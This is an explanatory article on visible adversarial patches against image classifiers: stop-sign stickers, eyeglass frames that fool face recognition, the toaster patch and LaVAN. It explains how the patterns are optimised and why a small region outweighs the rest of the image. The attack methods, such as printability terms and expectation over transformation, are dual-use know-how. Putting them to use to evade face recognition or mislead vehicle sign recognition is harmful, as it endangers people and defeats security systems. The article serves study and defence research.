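# Visible adversarial patches and stickers: cues that people see but disregard and image models count as evidence

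## Seeing a cue and counting it as evidence

A visible adversarial patch is a printed pattern, such as a sticker or the frame of a pair of glasses, that makes an image-recognition model misidentify something people still recognise. The standard example comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from fifteen combinations of distance and angle. An approaching driver would see a vandalised stop sign. From ten feet away, straight ahead, the researchers' road-sign classifier assigned a probability of 0.77 to Speed Limit 45 and no more than 0.04 to Stop. Without the stickers, the same classifier identified the sign correctly from every position.

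Putting stickers on a stop sign is a laborious way to cause a crash. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, with no knowledge of machine learning. But a person would also fail to recognize a sign covered by a bag, because the bag hides the evidence that it is a stop sign. Stickers are far more informative about how the classifier uses that evidence, because they leave most of it visible.

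### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 1 for the strength of red, green and blue. An image of width W and height H is therefore a list x of W × H × 3 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes x and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. The stop-sign classifier had 17 categories, all American road signs.

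Most of the classifiers in the early work on patches are convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of the numbers in the layer before it, so a number in an early layer depends on a few adjacent pixels and a number in a late layer can depend on most of the image. The last layer produces one raw score per category, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to z_N into probabilities:

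pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The category with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, although a designer can set a threshold below which the system gives no answer.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the ratio of any two probabilities is exp(zₐ − z_b). The probabilities of 0.77 for Speed Limit 45 and 0.04 for Lane Ends mean that the first logit was about 3 units higher. From five feet away and 15 degrees to the side, the probabilities were 0.39 for Speed Limit 45 and 0.30 for Stop, so the first logit was only about a quarter of a unit higher, but the label was the same. A probability of 0.77 therefore reflects how far one score exceeded sixteen others, not how closely the photograph resembles a speed-limit sign.

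During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in all these sums until the correct category usually has the highest total across a large set of labelled photographs. Each label gives the category but doesn't specify which pixels should count towards it.

### Adversarial examples and two limits on the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly, as an input that someone has designed to make a model give a wrong answer. This definition covers the stop sign. Much of the literature uses a narrower one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, reserves the term for a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. The narrow usage goes back to the discovery of adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a change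 people can hardly perceive was enough to make a network misclassify an image. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images, an effect researchers call transfer.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The stop-sign attack was targeted, and the wrong answer it was designed to produce was Speed Limit 45.

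Some limit on the attacker is necessary, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. Two limits dominate. Under the first, the small perturbation, the attacker may change every number in the image, but none by more than a small amount ε. The permitted images are

{ x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

with all values staying between 0 and 1. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda with ε at 0.007, which matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The network's answer changed to gibbon.

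Under the second limit, the visible patch, the attacker may change only one region, but may put anything there. In the notation of Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, lightly adapted, the permitted images are

{ (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ q : m ∈ M, q any image }

Here m is a mask, a grid with 1 inside the region and 0 everywhere else, M is the set of masks of the permitted size, and ⊙ multiplies two grids position by position. The formula replaces the photograph with q inside the region and leaves the rest unchanged.

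The two limits spread the change differently. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these models, contains 150,528 numbers. With ε at 2/255, less than one per cent of the range, the attacker can change every number, for a total change of at most about 1,180. A patch over 3 per cent of the pixels changes only about 4,500 numbers, but each can change by as much as 1, so the total can approach 4,500.

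Goodfellow and colleagues explained why the tiny changes have an effect. In a single weighted sum of the n numbers in an image, let the weights have average size a. An attacker who raises each number by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative increases the sum by ε × a × n. Each change is small, but the increase can be large because there are so many inputs. By the same arithmetic, a patch that covers k numbers can increase the sum by at most a × k, if the weights there are of average size. With the figures above, the patch's maximum is larger. A deep network is not a single weighted sum, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that confining attackers to a small region need not limit them much if they can change anything inside it.

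Both limits apply to pixel values rather than to what people perceive. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel makes a large numerical difference that people would barely notice. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues more generally that numerical closeness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. A change confined to one region can still be hard to see. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) built patches that people find very hard to spot, by placing them where the image can hide large changes and keeping the base colour of the pixels there. Visible patches are therefore a subset of localised attacks.

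### Imperceptible and inconspicuous

Something is imperceptible if people cannot detect it, and inconspicuous if it arouses no suspicion. The second is much easier to achieve. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterns on eyeglass frames to mislead face-recognition systems. They wanted neither a bystander nor a guard watching the camera feed to notice that an attack was taking place. A change can meet that standard if people cannot detect it, or if they see it but it looks natural. Glasses meet it, at least in principle. Heavy make-up can also defeat face recognition, but it may fail the standard because people stare.

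Like the glasses, the stop-sign stickers are visible but meant to be disregarded. Eykholt and colleagues made them look like graffiti, reasoning that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it. They also wanted the change to be visible because a camera might not register a very faint one. Brown, Mané and colleagues went further in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) and did not try to be subtle at all. When they placed a colourful sticker on a table beside a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97 per cent confidence to "toaster" with 99 per cent. They thought people who noticed the sticker might take it for art.

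### Three ways of being unmoved by a cue

In all of these cases the person still gives the same answer (panda, stop sign or banana), but can arrive at it in quite different ways.

Sometimes a person does not detect the cue. The altered panda photograph, for example, looks identical to the original, so a viewer has no opinion about the difference.

Sometimes a person sees the cue but finds no meaning in it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) describes images of coloured static, like that on an untuned television, which a network might label "armadillo". Anyone can see the static, but most people would not connect it with an animal unprompted.

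Sometimes a person understands the cue but judges it irrelevant to the category. One version of the stop-sign stickers spelled out LOVE and HATE. A driver can understand both words and know that they have no bearing on whether to stop. The toaster sticker may work the same way, since Zhou and Firestone remark that it looks quite like a toaster. A person can agree that it does and still say that the picture shows a banana with a sticker next to it.

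We can learn how people weigh evidence only from cases in which they detect the cue. Suppose, as a simplification, that a person makes a judgement by adding up cues, each multiplied by a weight. If a cue reaches the eye with a strength of zero, the product is zero whatever the weight, so the person's answer is compatible with any weight. If the person detects the cue and their answer stays the same, we can infer that the cue had too little weight to change it. With the static, the person links the pattern to "armadillo" very weakly or not at all. With LOVE and HATE, the person readily understands the words but discounts their meaning because it concerns the wrong thing.

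Telling these cases apart takes more than asking people what they see. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) showed this with sound. Earlier researchers had distorted spoken commands so that a speech-recognition program still accepted them but listeners heard noise, and none of those listeners could write down the words. Lepori and Firestone set easier tasks, and their listeners could tell the distorted speech from the same clips played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and solve simple sums posed in it. They had picked up some of the meaning without being able to report it. A person who calls a patch "just a pattern" may likewise be taking in more than that description suggests.

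### Why slight perturbations are weak evidence

For years the panda was the main example used to argue that networks and people recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. Zhou and Firestone object that it may only reflect the limited acuity, resolution and contrast sensitivity of human vision. Some of the famous perturbations are too small to change the value of any pixel as a monitor displays it, so no viewer could respond to them. The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* adds that people have to look at a picture through their eyes, whereas a network usually receives the pixel values directly. People and networks are then not judging the same input. A difference in their answers could come entirely from the early stages of vision, or from the screen, and so wouldn't show how either of them gets from visual features to a category.

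This argument establishes a possibility, but later evidence limits how widely it applies. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph, one of which had been perturbed to raise a network's score for, for example, "cat". Asked which version was more like a cat, and given as long as they liked to look, people picked the perturbed one slightly more often than chance. The experiments used perturbations as weak as 2 steps on the 255-step scale. At least some slight perturbations therefore get through the eye and push people in the same direction as the network.

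The effect on people's choices was only a few percentage points, even though the design made it easier to detect by showing the same object in both pictures, so that people could not choose based on the object itself. Veerabadran and colleagues call the original content the predominant signal and the perturbation the subordinate one, and observe that networks follow the subordinate signal. In ordinary viewing, people go with the predominant signal. This is a difference in weighting, but with perturbations this faint, it is hard to separate from a difference in how much of the signal people and networks receive.

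Visible patches largely separate seeing a cue from counting it as evidence. People can see the toaster sticker, so the model's error can't be explained by the model detecting something they can't. A printed patch also has to work after being printed and photographed, which rules out the digital noise Zhou and Firestone mention, whose pixel values no screen can display. A viewer at a distance could still miss very fine detail inside a patch, so the separation is imperfect, but it is much clearer than in the panda example.

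### What the error could consist in

When a cue is visible to a person and present in the model's input but changes only the model's answer, there are three broad explanations. More than one can be true at once, and the mix may differ between patches.

- The model uses different evidence. Training may have picked out patterns that go with a category in the photographs but mean nothing to people. A patch full of such patterns would look like noise, and people would struggle to guess which category it was for.
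- The model uses the same evidence with different weights. The sticker looks somewhat like a toaster to everybody, and the network lets that resemblance outweigh a whole banana. People who had to guess the model's answer should then do better than chance.
- The model answers a different question. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing: a cloud can look like a dog, and a snakeskin shoe has the features of a snake, without anyone mistaking either. A classifier that has to pick one label from a list has no way to express the distinction. In that case some of the error should disappear once the model can report both a banana and a toaster-like sticker.

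## How the patterns are found and made to work in print

Training an image model means adjusting its weights until the correct category scores highest for the training photographs. To find an adversarial pattern, a program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead, until a wrong category scores highest. This worked on screen from the start. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers worked out how to make the patterns still work when printed and photographed from different viewpoints.

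### Searching with gradients

The program needs a single number to reduce, called the loss. For a targeted attack the usual choice is

L = −log p_target

where p_target is the probability the network gives to the wrong answer the attacker wants. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and it falls towards 0 as the probability approaches 1. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct answer instead.

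To decide how to change the pixels, the program computes the gradient, which gives, for every number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Networks consist of operations with known derivatives, because training depends on them, so one pass back through the network yields the whole gradient. The program then takes a small step that lowers the loss,

r ← r − α × g

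where r is the pattern, g is the gradient and α is the size of the step, and repeats this a few hundred times or more. Nobody has to specify what the pattern should look like. Someone does have to supply the network's weights, which makes this a white-box attack, one made with access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack the attacker lacks that access.

A pattern made for one photograph can depend on that photograph's exact pixel values and stop working when the camera moves. The remedy is to minimise the average loss over many views:

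minimise over r: the average, over views v, of L(v with r in place)

If a change to the pattern helps in one view but hurts in most others, the average goes up and the search moves away from that change. The three founding studies all use this idea and differ mostly in what they count as a view.

### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues wanted to make a network misidentify the wearer either as anyone else (dodging) or as one particular person (impersonation). They used a published network that recognises 2,622 celebrities and trained two more on top of it, one for 10 people and one for 143. Both new networks could recognise the three researchers who would wear the glasses.

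They began on the computer, where they could change any pixel of the face. Every attempt succeeded at both goals, and the average change was 1.7 per pixel, probably too slight for people to notice. Recolouring a real face that precisely would be nearly impossible. When they printed a pattern and scanned it, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, about thirteen times the size of the change they needed to preserve. The changes in a printed pattern therefore have to be larger than the errors from the printer and the camera, which makes them visible.

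Strong colours are acceptable on glasses. The frames covered about 6.5 per cent of the pixels, and the program could choose any colour within that area. In digital tests, this worked nearly as well as altering the whole face. All dodging attempts succeeded, as did all impersonation attempts on the two smaller networks and 91.67 per cent of those on the 2,622-person network.

For the printed frames the program minimised a sum of three terms:

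Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The first term sums the classification loss for the target t over a set of photographs x of the wearer. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other terms.

TV, or total variation, measures how abruptly the colour changes from one pixel to the next:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A low value means smooth patches of colour. Cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled pattern would lose its detail. Smooth colouring also looks more like something a person might wear.

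The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far a pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce. For each pixel, the program multiplies together the distances between its colour and 30 printable colours, so the product is zero if the pixel matches any of them. The score is the sum of these products over all pixels, and it is low when most of the pattern is printable. Sharif and colleagues also measured how the printer distorted colours and corrected for it. At every step of the search, the program shifted the eyeglass frames by up to three pixels and tilted them by up to four degrees, because glasses move on a face.

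The search took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop with about 30 photographs. Printing a pair of eyeglass frames on glossy paper cost 22 cents. The wearers then sat for 30 to 50 photographs per session, indoors, at a fixed distance, with a neutral expression and slight changes of pose. The networks had correctly identified the wearers in every photograph taken without the glasses.

| Wearer | Network | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
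|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, man of 41 | 10 people | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| A | 143 people | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B, woman of 24 | 10 people | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| B | 143 people | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| C, man of 24 | 10 people | 80% (larger frames) | Clive Owen | 16.13% (larger frames) | 0% |
| C | 143 people | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

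The last column shows results under a stricter test, in which the system accepts an identity only if its probability exceeds 0.85 on the small network or 0.90 on the large one. Dodging was easier than impersonation. Impersonation worked most of the time except in two cases, where it succeeded in about one photograph in six. The researchers had picked the targets at random, not for their difficulty. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some targets are especially hard for some wearers to impersonate.

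With frames of the normal size, wearer C could not dodge the small network in any photograph. He needed larger frames, covering 10 per cent of the image, to dodge it in 80 per cent of photographs. Sharif and colleagues conjecture that this was because he was the only person in its training photographs who wore glasses, so the network may have learned to count glasses as evidence for him. If so, any frames, whatever their pattern, would have pushed the network's answer back towards his name.

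They did not test this directly, but in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) later pasted ordinary, non-adversarial glasses onto test photographs. A network trained to recognise 10 people misidentified 7.81 per cent of the photographs, and one trained to recognise 143 people misidentified 26.87 per cent. The researchers suspected that some people's training photographs had never included glasses. After they added pictures with glasses to the training set, the error rate fell below 5 per cent. Since plain glasses alone could cause errors, part of the dodging in 2016 may have needed no special pattern. The impersonations are more reliable evidence of the pattern's effect, because plain glasses led the networks to mistake a face for a chosen other person less than 1 per cent of the time.

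The 2019 study also retested the old method on four networks trained with glasses added to everyone's pictures, this time with the wearers moving their heads. On average, dodging succeeded in 67 per cent of video frames and impersonation in 31 per cent. The man who had been Wearer C dodged in no video frames on three of the networks and in 36 per cent on the fourth, while his two colleagues each dodged in at least 82 per cent on every network. Glasses were no longer peculiar to him in the training data. The 2016 conjecture may still be right about the 2016 network, but something else about his face or his photographs seems to have made dodging hard for him.

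The new method succeeded more often, at 97 per cent for dodging and 70 per cent for impersonation. It trains a second network, a generator, to produce frames that both cause the error and resemble 16,680 images of real designs. The 70 per cent somewhat overstates its success, because the researchers moved on to another random target when an impersonation failed. When Sharif and colleagues included changes of lighting in the search, the same man dodged in 88 per cent of images under varied light, compared with 40 per cent when they left lighting out. With so few trials, the difference was only marginally significant. On one of the two families of networks, facing ten degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of success.

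The same glasses pattern can work for many people. A set of ten patterns, made from photographs of 100 people, let more than 90 per cent of the remaining people dodge recognition, at least in digital tests. When 301 participants sorted frames into real and computer-generated designs, they marked 61 per cent of the real frames as real, compared with 45 per cent of the new printed attack frames and 34 per cent of those made by the 2016 method. People could often tell that the early frames were odd, at least when asked to look.

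### The objection from distance

While a person at a desk stays in roughly the same place in the camera's view, a road sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the picture as a car approaches. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that this change in size would make physical attacks on cars fail. They altered photographs of stop signs with the standard methods of the time, which spread the changes over the whole sign. They then printed the altered photographs on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres away.

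The researchers attacked YOLO, an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole image. From half a metre, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs but only 29 per cent of those altered by one of the stronger methods. From a metre and a half, it found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones. The attack made almost no difference at that distance, but YOLO was also missing most of the unaltered signs. When the researchers printed larger altered signs, fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign and drove towards it, YOLO rarely mislabelled them. In one case it reported a sports ball for two frames and a stop sign in the rest, so a car that took a majority vote over successive frames would have identified the sign correctly.

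Contrary to their other results, Lu and colleagues found that some patterns made against a road-sign classifier were more effective from further away, which they attributed to the patterns' coarser texture. They ended by asking whether anyone could construct a pattern that works from most distances and angles.

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He showed a picture of a cat, altered so that a network labelled it "desktop computer", and enlarging it by a factor of just 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". The usual search had considered the picture at only one size. When he rescaled it at random during the search, he obtained a single image that fooled the network at every size he wanted. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the search made the image robust to those too.

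Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a general method, expectation over transformation. It looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen range, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or the rendering of a solid object from some angle. E is the average over all such draws. The second term penalises the visible difference d between the altered object and the original x, as the camera would record them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so at each step the program averages the gradients over a fresh random sample of transformations.

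The method also worked on solid objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a network classify it as a rifle, then photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The network classified 82 of the photographs as a rifle, 16 as something else wrong and 2 as a turtle. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the results were 59 espresso, 31 something else wrong and 10 baseball. The objection about distance therefore held for the patterns that Lu and colleagues had tested, but not in general.

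Athalye and colleagues found, however, that making a pattern robust to a wider range of transformations requires a larger change to the object. A pattern that must survive rotation, movement and rescaling has to be stronger than one that must survive only a modest rotation. This is a second reason, besides printing error, that physical patterns tend to be visible, and it would remain even with a perfect printer.

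### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues tackled the road sign itself. They doubted that simulated transformations capture everything that happens outdoors, so they averaged over two kinds of view: photographs of real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and computer-made variants of them with random crops, brightness changes and distortions. The program minimised

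λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)]

The first term discourages large changes. The non-printability score comes from the eyeglass study. The last term is again a classification loss J, averaged over views xᵢ, for a classifier f and a target label y*. Tᵢ moves the pattern δ with the sign, so if the sign is tilted in a photograph, the pattern tilts by the same amount.

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, because an attacker can't repaint the background, which also changes as the car moves. To place the mask, Eykholt and colleagues ran the search twice. In the first run, the pattern could cover the whole sign, under a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The remaining changes clustered where the classifier's output was easiest to change. In the second run, they put the mask on those places and computed the final pattern inside it.

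The researchers could choose the outline of the mask, so they made the stickers look like graffiti. One version had black and white blocks resembling abstract art, and the other spelled LOVE and HATE. Gilmer and colleagues call these signs "far from subtle", but the stickers were meant to avoid suspicion rather than to be hard to see.

In the laboratory, the researchers first photographed each sign from fixed positions, and counted a success only if the classifier had correctly identified the clean sign from the same position. The abstract stickers produced Speed Limit 45 in all 15 photographs. The lettering did so in two thirds of its photographs, possibly because the printed pieces did not quite match the computed regions. The researchers then filmed with a phone while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The abstract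 stickers produced the target label in 84.8 per cent of those frames, so the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed as a safeguard would have given the wrong label.

A second classifier, trained mostly on German road signs, was about as vulnerable. Stickers made for it caused it to classify a stop sign as Speed Limit 80 in 80 per cent of the laboratory positions and 87.5 per cent of the road frames. It had recognised 99.4 per cent of the researchers' own photographs of stop signs, so poor recognition of ordinary signs can't explain the result. The method also worked on household objects and a general-purpose classifier. With one sticker on the object, this classifier labelled a microwave oven as a phone in 90 per cent of photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4 per cent. It did not recognise the mug in any of the photographs.

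One weakness in the procedure was that the researchers cut out the sign by hand before classifying each picture. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker study. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping closely around a sign and resizing the crop to 32 by 32 pixels makes a distant sign look much like a near one, which removes the variation the stickers were supposed to withstand. A detector has to place its own box around the sign, never quite accurately, and may also use the sign's surroundings.

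Eykholt and colleagues later tested the effect of cropping by cropping the pictures at random while keeping most of the sign in view. The first classifier then gave the target label in 70 per cent of cases and a wrong label of any kind in 90 per cent. The second gave the target label in 60 per cent and a wrong label of any kind in 100 per cent. Careful cropping had helped, but it did not explain the whole effect. The point about detectors still held, because stickers made for a classifier do not automatically work on a different kind of system.

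Two months later the critics made patterns that fooled detectors. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) searched for a pattern that lowered the detector's average "stop sign" score over frames from 12 videos. A tiny change was enough to fool the detector on a single image, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign heavily, even when they added a penalty for departing from a normal stop sign. They printed three such signs. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third and most extreme was more effective, although they acknowledge that poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

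*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the method of Eykholt and colleagues, whose original patterns were not enough to fool detectors. One kind of sticker made detectors miss a real stop sign, and another made them report a stop sign where there was none. YOLO failed to detect a stickered sign in almost all frames of a video test described in Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*. *ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with conspicuous patterns. According to the paper, people would probably notice them and might even guess their purpose, but would still recognize the stop sign.

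### The toaster patch

The glasses belong on a face and the stickers on a sign. Brown and colleagues wanted a pattern that belongs nowhere in particular, which an attacker could print without knowing what else would be in the picture. They searched for the patch p that maximises

E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))]

The function A takes the patch, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result into the image x at the location l. The average runs over t, x and l, so each step of the search places the patch on a different photograph, with a new position, size and angle. Earlier searches had included many views of one object, but this one keeps changing the object too, so it can find only patterns that work whatever surrounds them.

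"Adversarial Patch" compared several ways of making a patch that causes image classifiers to answer "toaster", using five well-known classifiers. One patch was made on a single network and attacked that same network. Another was made on all five networks and attacked all of them. For a black-box test, in which the target network isn't used to make the patch, the researchers made a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 test photographs and counted how often the answer became "toaster".

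The control was a picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way. If the patch worked only because it looked like a toaster, a real toaster of the same size should have worked at least as well, but it did much worse. The network must be responding to something in the patch that a photograph of a toaster has less of or lacks. Brown and colleagues think that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object, and that a classifier limited to one label labels the most salient item.

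A patch can also be disguised, so it need not look like the colourful disc in the best-known photograph. Brown and colleagues made a patch that stayed close to a tie-dye design and had the shape of a peace sign, and it kept much of its effect.

That photograph of the sticker beside the banana comes from the physical test, for which the researchers printed the patch made on all five networks with an ordinary colour printer. It shows that the effect can occur in print but not how often, because it records a single scene and the classifier that labelled it "toaster", VGG16, was one of the five. The researchers also tested the patch on Demitasse, an image-recognition phone app whose internals they had not used. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest that one possible reason is that they had not adjusted its colours for printing, unlike the eyeglass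 study. They also advise keeping the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright, so its effect still depends on its orientation.

### On the object or beside it

All three patterns come from the same kind of search, but some rely more on their surroundings than others. The 2016 glasses were made for one wearer, and the stickers for fixed positions on one type of sign, while the toaster patch can go into any scene. A pattern that has to work in more situations tends to need more strength or area. By contrast, Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fooled a network on most images by changing one pixel in each 32-by-32-pixel picture, but the attacker could tailor that pixel to the image and accepted any wrong answer.

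Glasses also cover the area around the eyes, and stickers cover part of the sign, in places chosen because the classifier is sensitive there. Some of the error could therefore come from covering those areas rather than from the pattern. The plain glasses of 2019 show that this is a real concern for dodging. It is less serious for targeted attacks, since hiding part of a stop sign might lower a classifier's confidence but would not by itself make it output the same speed limit from 15 different positions.

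The toaster patch can work without covering any of the object. In the tests on 400 photographs, it was placed at random and must sometimes have covered the object, but on the table it lay next to a banana that was still fully visible. The model gave "toaster" 99 per cent, which left about 1 per cent for all other categories combined. By the softmax formula, the toaster logit was therefore more than 4 units above the banana logit.

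## How a small region outweighs the rest of the image

The sticker beside the banana changed the classifier's answer without hiding any of the fruit. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) produced the same effect with much smaller patterns. They replaced a square of 42 by 42 pixels in a photograph of 299 by 299, about 2 per cent of the area. The square was near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object. The classifier was Inception v3, one of the best of its time. Because the object stays uncovered, the picture still contains the evidence for the right answer, so the pattern in the corner must outweigh it.

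### A square in the corner

The search resembled the one for the toaster patch, except that it worked directly on logits. Each step raised the logit of the target category and lowered the logit of whichever category ranked highest. When Karmon and colleagues tailored a square to one photograph and one position, the target became the top answer in 91 per cent of cases. Moving one of these squares by a single pixel brought back the original answer with high confidence. When they ran the search over 100 photographs and random positions, it found squares that also worked on new photographs and in many positions.

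The squares with the highest success rates could not be printed, because in that version of the experiment the search could go outside the normal range of pixel values. Karmon and colleagues compare this to shining a very bright light into someone's eye. Reusable squares of this kind made the target the model's top answer in 89 per cent of tests on new photographs, and the model never kept its original answer. With pixel values that a real image can have, the target came top in 74.1 per cent of tests and the model dropped its original answer in 78.9 per cent. These lower figures are the relevant ones for visible patches, and they are still high for a square that covers 2 per cent of the picture.

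Success depended heavily on both the target category and the original picture. On a picture of a banana, the target's average probability was 0.98 with the "baseball" square but only 0.06 with the "volcano" square. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball has a distinctive local texture, which fits in a small square, whereas a volcano is recognisable mainly by its overall shape. Almost every square failed on pictures of an academic gown or a hatchet.

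Brown and colleagues suggested that a patch works because it is more salient to the network than anything else in the scene. Karmon and colleagues tested this on 2,800 patched pictures. They adjusted all the pixels of each picture step by step until the network gave its original answer again, and recorded where the adjustments were largest. The region with the largest single adjustment overlapped the patch in less than 1 per cent of pictures, compared with roughly 3 per cent expected for a region placed at random. When they ranked regions by total adjustment instead, the overlap rose to about 5 per cent for squares with realistic pixel values and stayed below 0.2 per cent for the others.

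Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) treat the salience account as refuted in their survey, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, but the gradient-based test supports a narrower conclusion. Gradients reflect only the effect of slight changes, and the search that produced the patch may already have pushed it to a point where such changes make little difference. Removing the patch altogether is a large change, and it restores the network's original classification because it restores the unaltered photograph. The patch therefore causes the error even when the gradients highlight other regions, though they don't show how it does so.

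### Local evidence and the average

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a coarse grid of positions. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid is 7 by 7. Each position i has a list of numbers, the feature vector uᵢ. The network averages these vectors over all n positions and then takes a weighted sum of the result, with weights wₖ, to get the logit for category k. Swapping the order of an average and a weighted sum makes no difference to the result, so (leaving out a constant)

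zₖ = wₖ · (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ (wₖ · uᵢ)

The local evidence for category k at position i is wₖ · uᵢ, the score that this position alone contributes. The logit for category k is the unweighted average of the local evidence over all positions.

In PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues used this identity to find out what a patch does inside ResNet-50. They attacked photographs with a patch covering 3 per cent of the pixels. At each position, they took the category with the highest local evidence as a local prediction, then counted how many of these predictions were wrong.

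| Photographs | Wrong local answers, no patch | Wrong local answers, with patch | Wrong final answers, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette (10 of those categories) | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories, tiny images) | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

The patch covered 3 per cent of each picture but changed the local answer from right to wrong at a quarter to two fifths of the positions. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect one position. In ResNet-50 it measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole photograph, so in principle every position depends on every pixel. But pixels near the centre of a position's receptive field affect it far more strongly, which explains why the patch corrupts many positions but not all.

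The size of the local scores must matter as well as the patch's wide reach. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, about 60 per cent of the local answers are wrong, yet ResNet-50 classifies 76.1 per cent of the photographs correctly. Wrong answers at most positions evidently do little harm when their scores are low or spread over many categories. With the patch on ImageNette, nearly 44 per cent of the local answers were still right, but almost every final answer was wrong, although the number of positions on each side would suggest a fairly close result.

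Xiang and colleagues plotted the large scores in the attacked photographs and found that local evidence for the wrong category was extremely high, far above the evidence for the true one. The network allows this because local evidence has no upper limit, and a plain average adds each extreme value at full size before dividing by the number of positions.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they show the arithmetic. Suppose that a banana lies on a table with a patch next to it, and the network has 49 positions. At 47 of them, the local evidence is 4 for banana and 0 for toaster. At the two positions nearest the patch, it is 0 for banana and 120 for toaster. The logits are

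banana: (47 × 4) / 49 = 3.84

toaster: (2 × 120) / 49 = 4.90

Toaster has the higher overall score, although 47 of the 49 positions favour banana. If these were the only two categories, softmax would give toaster a probability of about 74 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, the other two positions would each need a toaster score of about 207.

Capping every local score at 10 leaves the banana logit at 3.84 and lowers the toaster logit to (2 × 10) / 49 = 0.41. The two positions still favour toaster, but the cap limits how much any one position can contribute.

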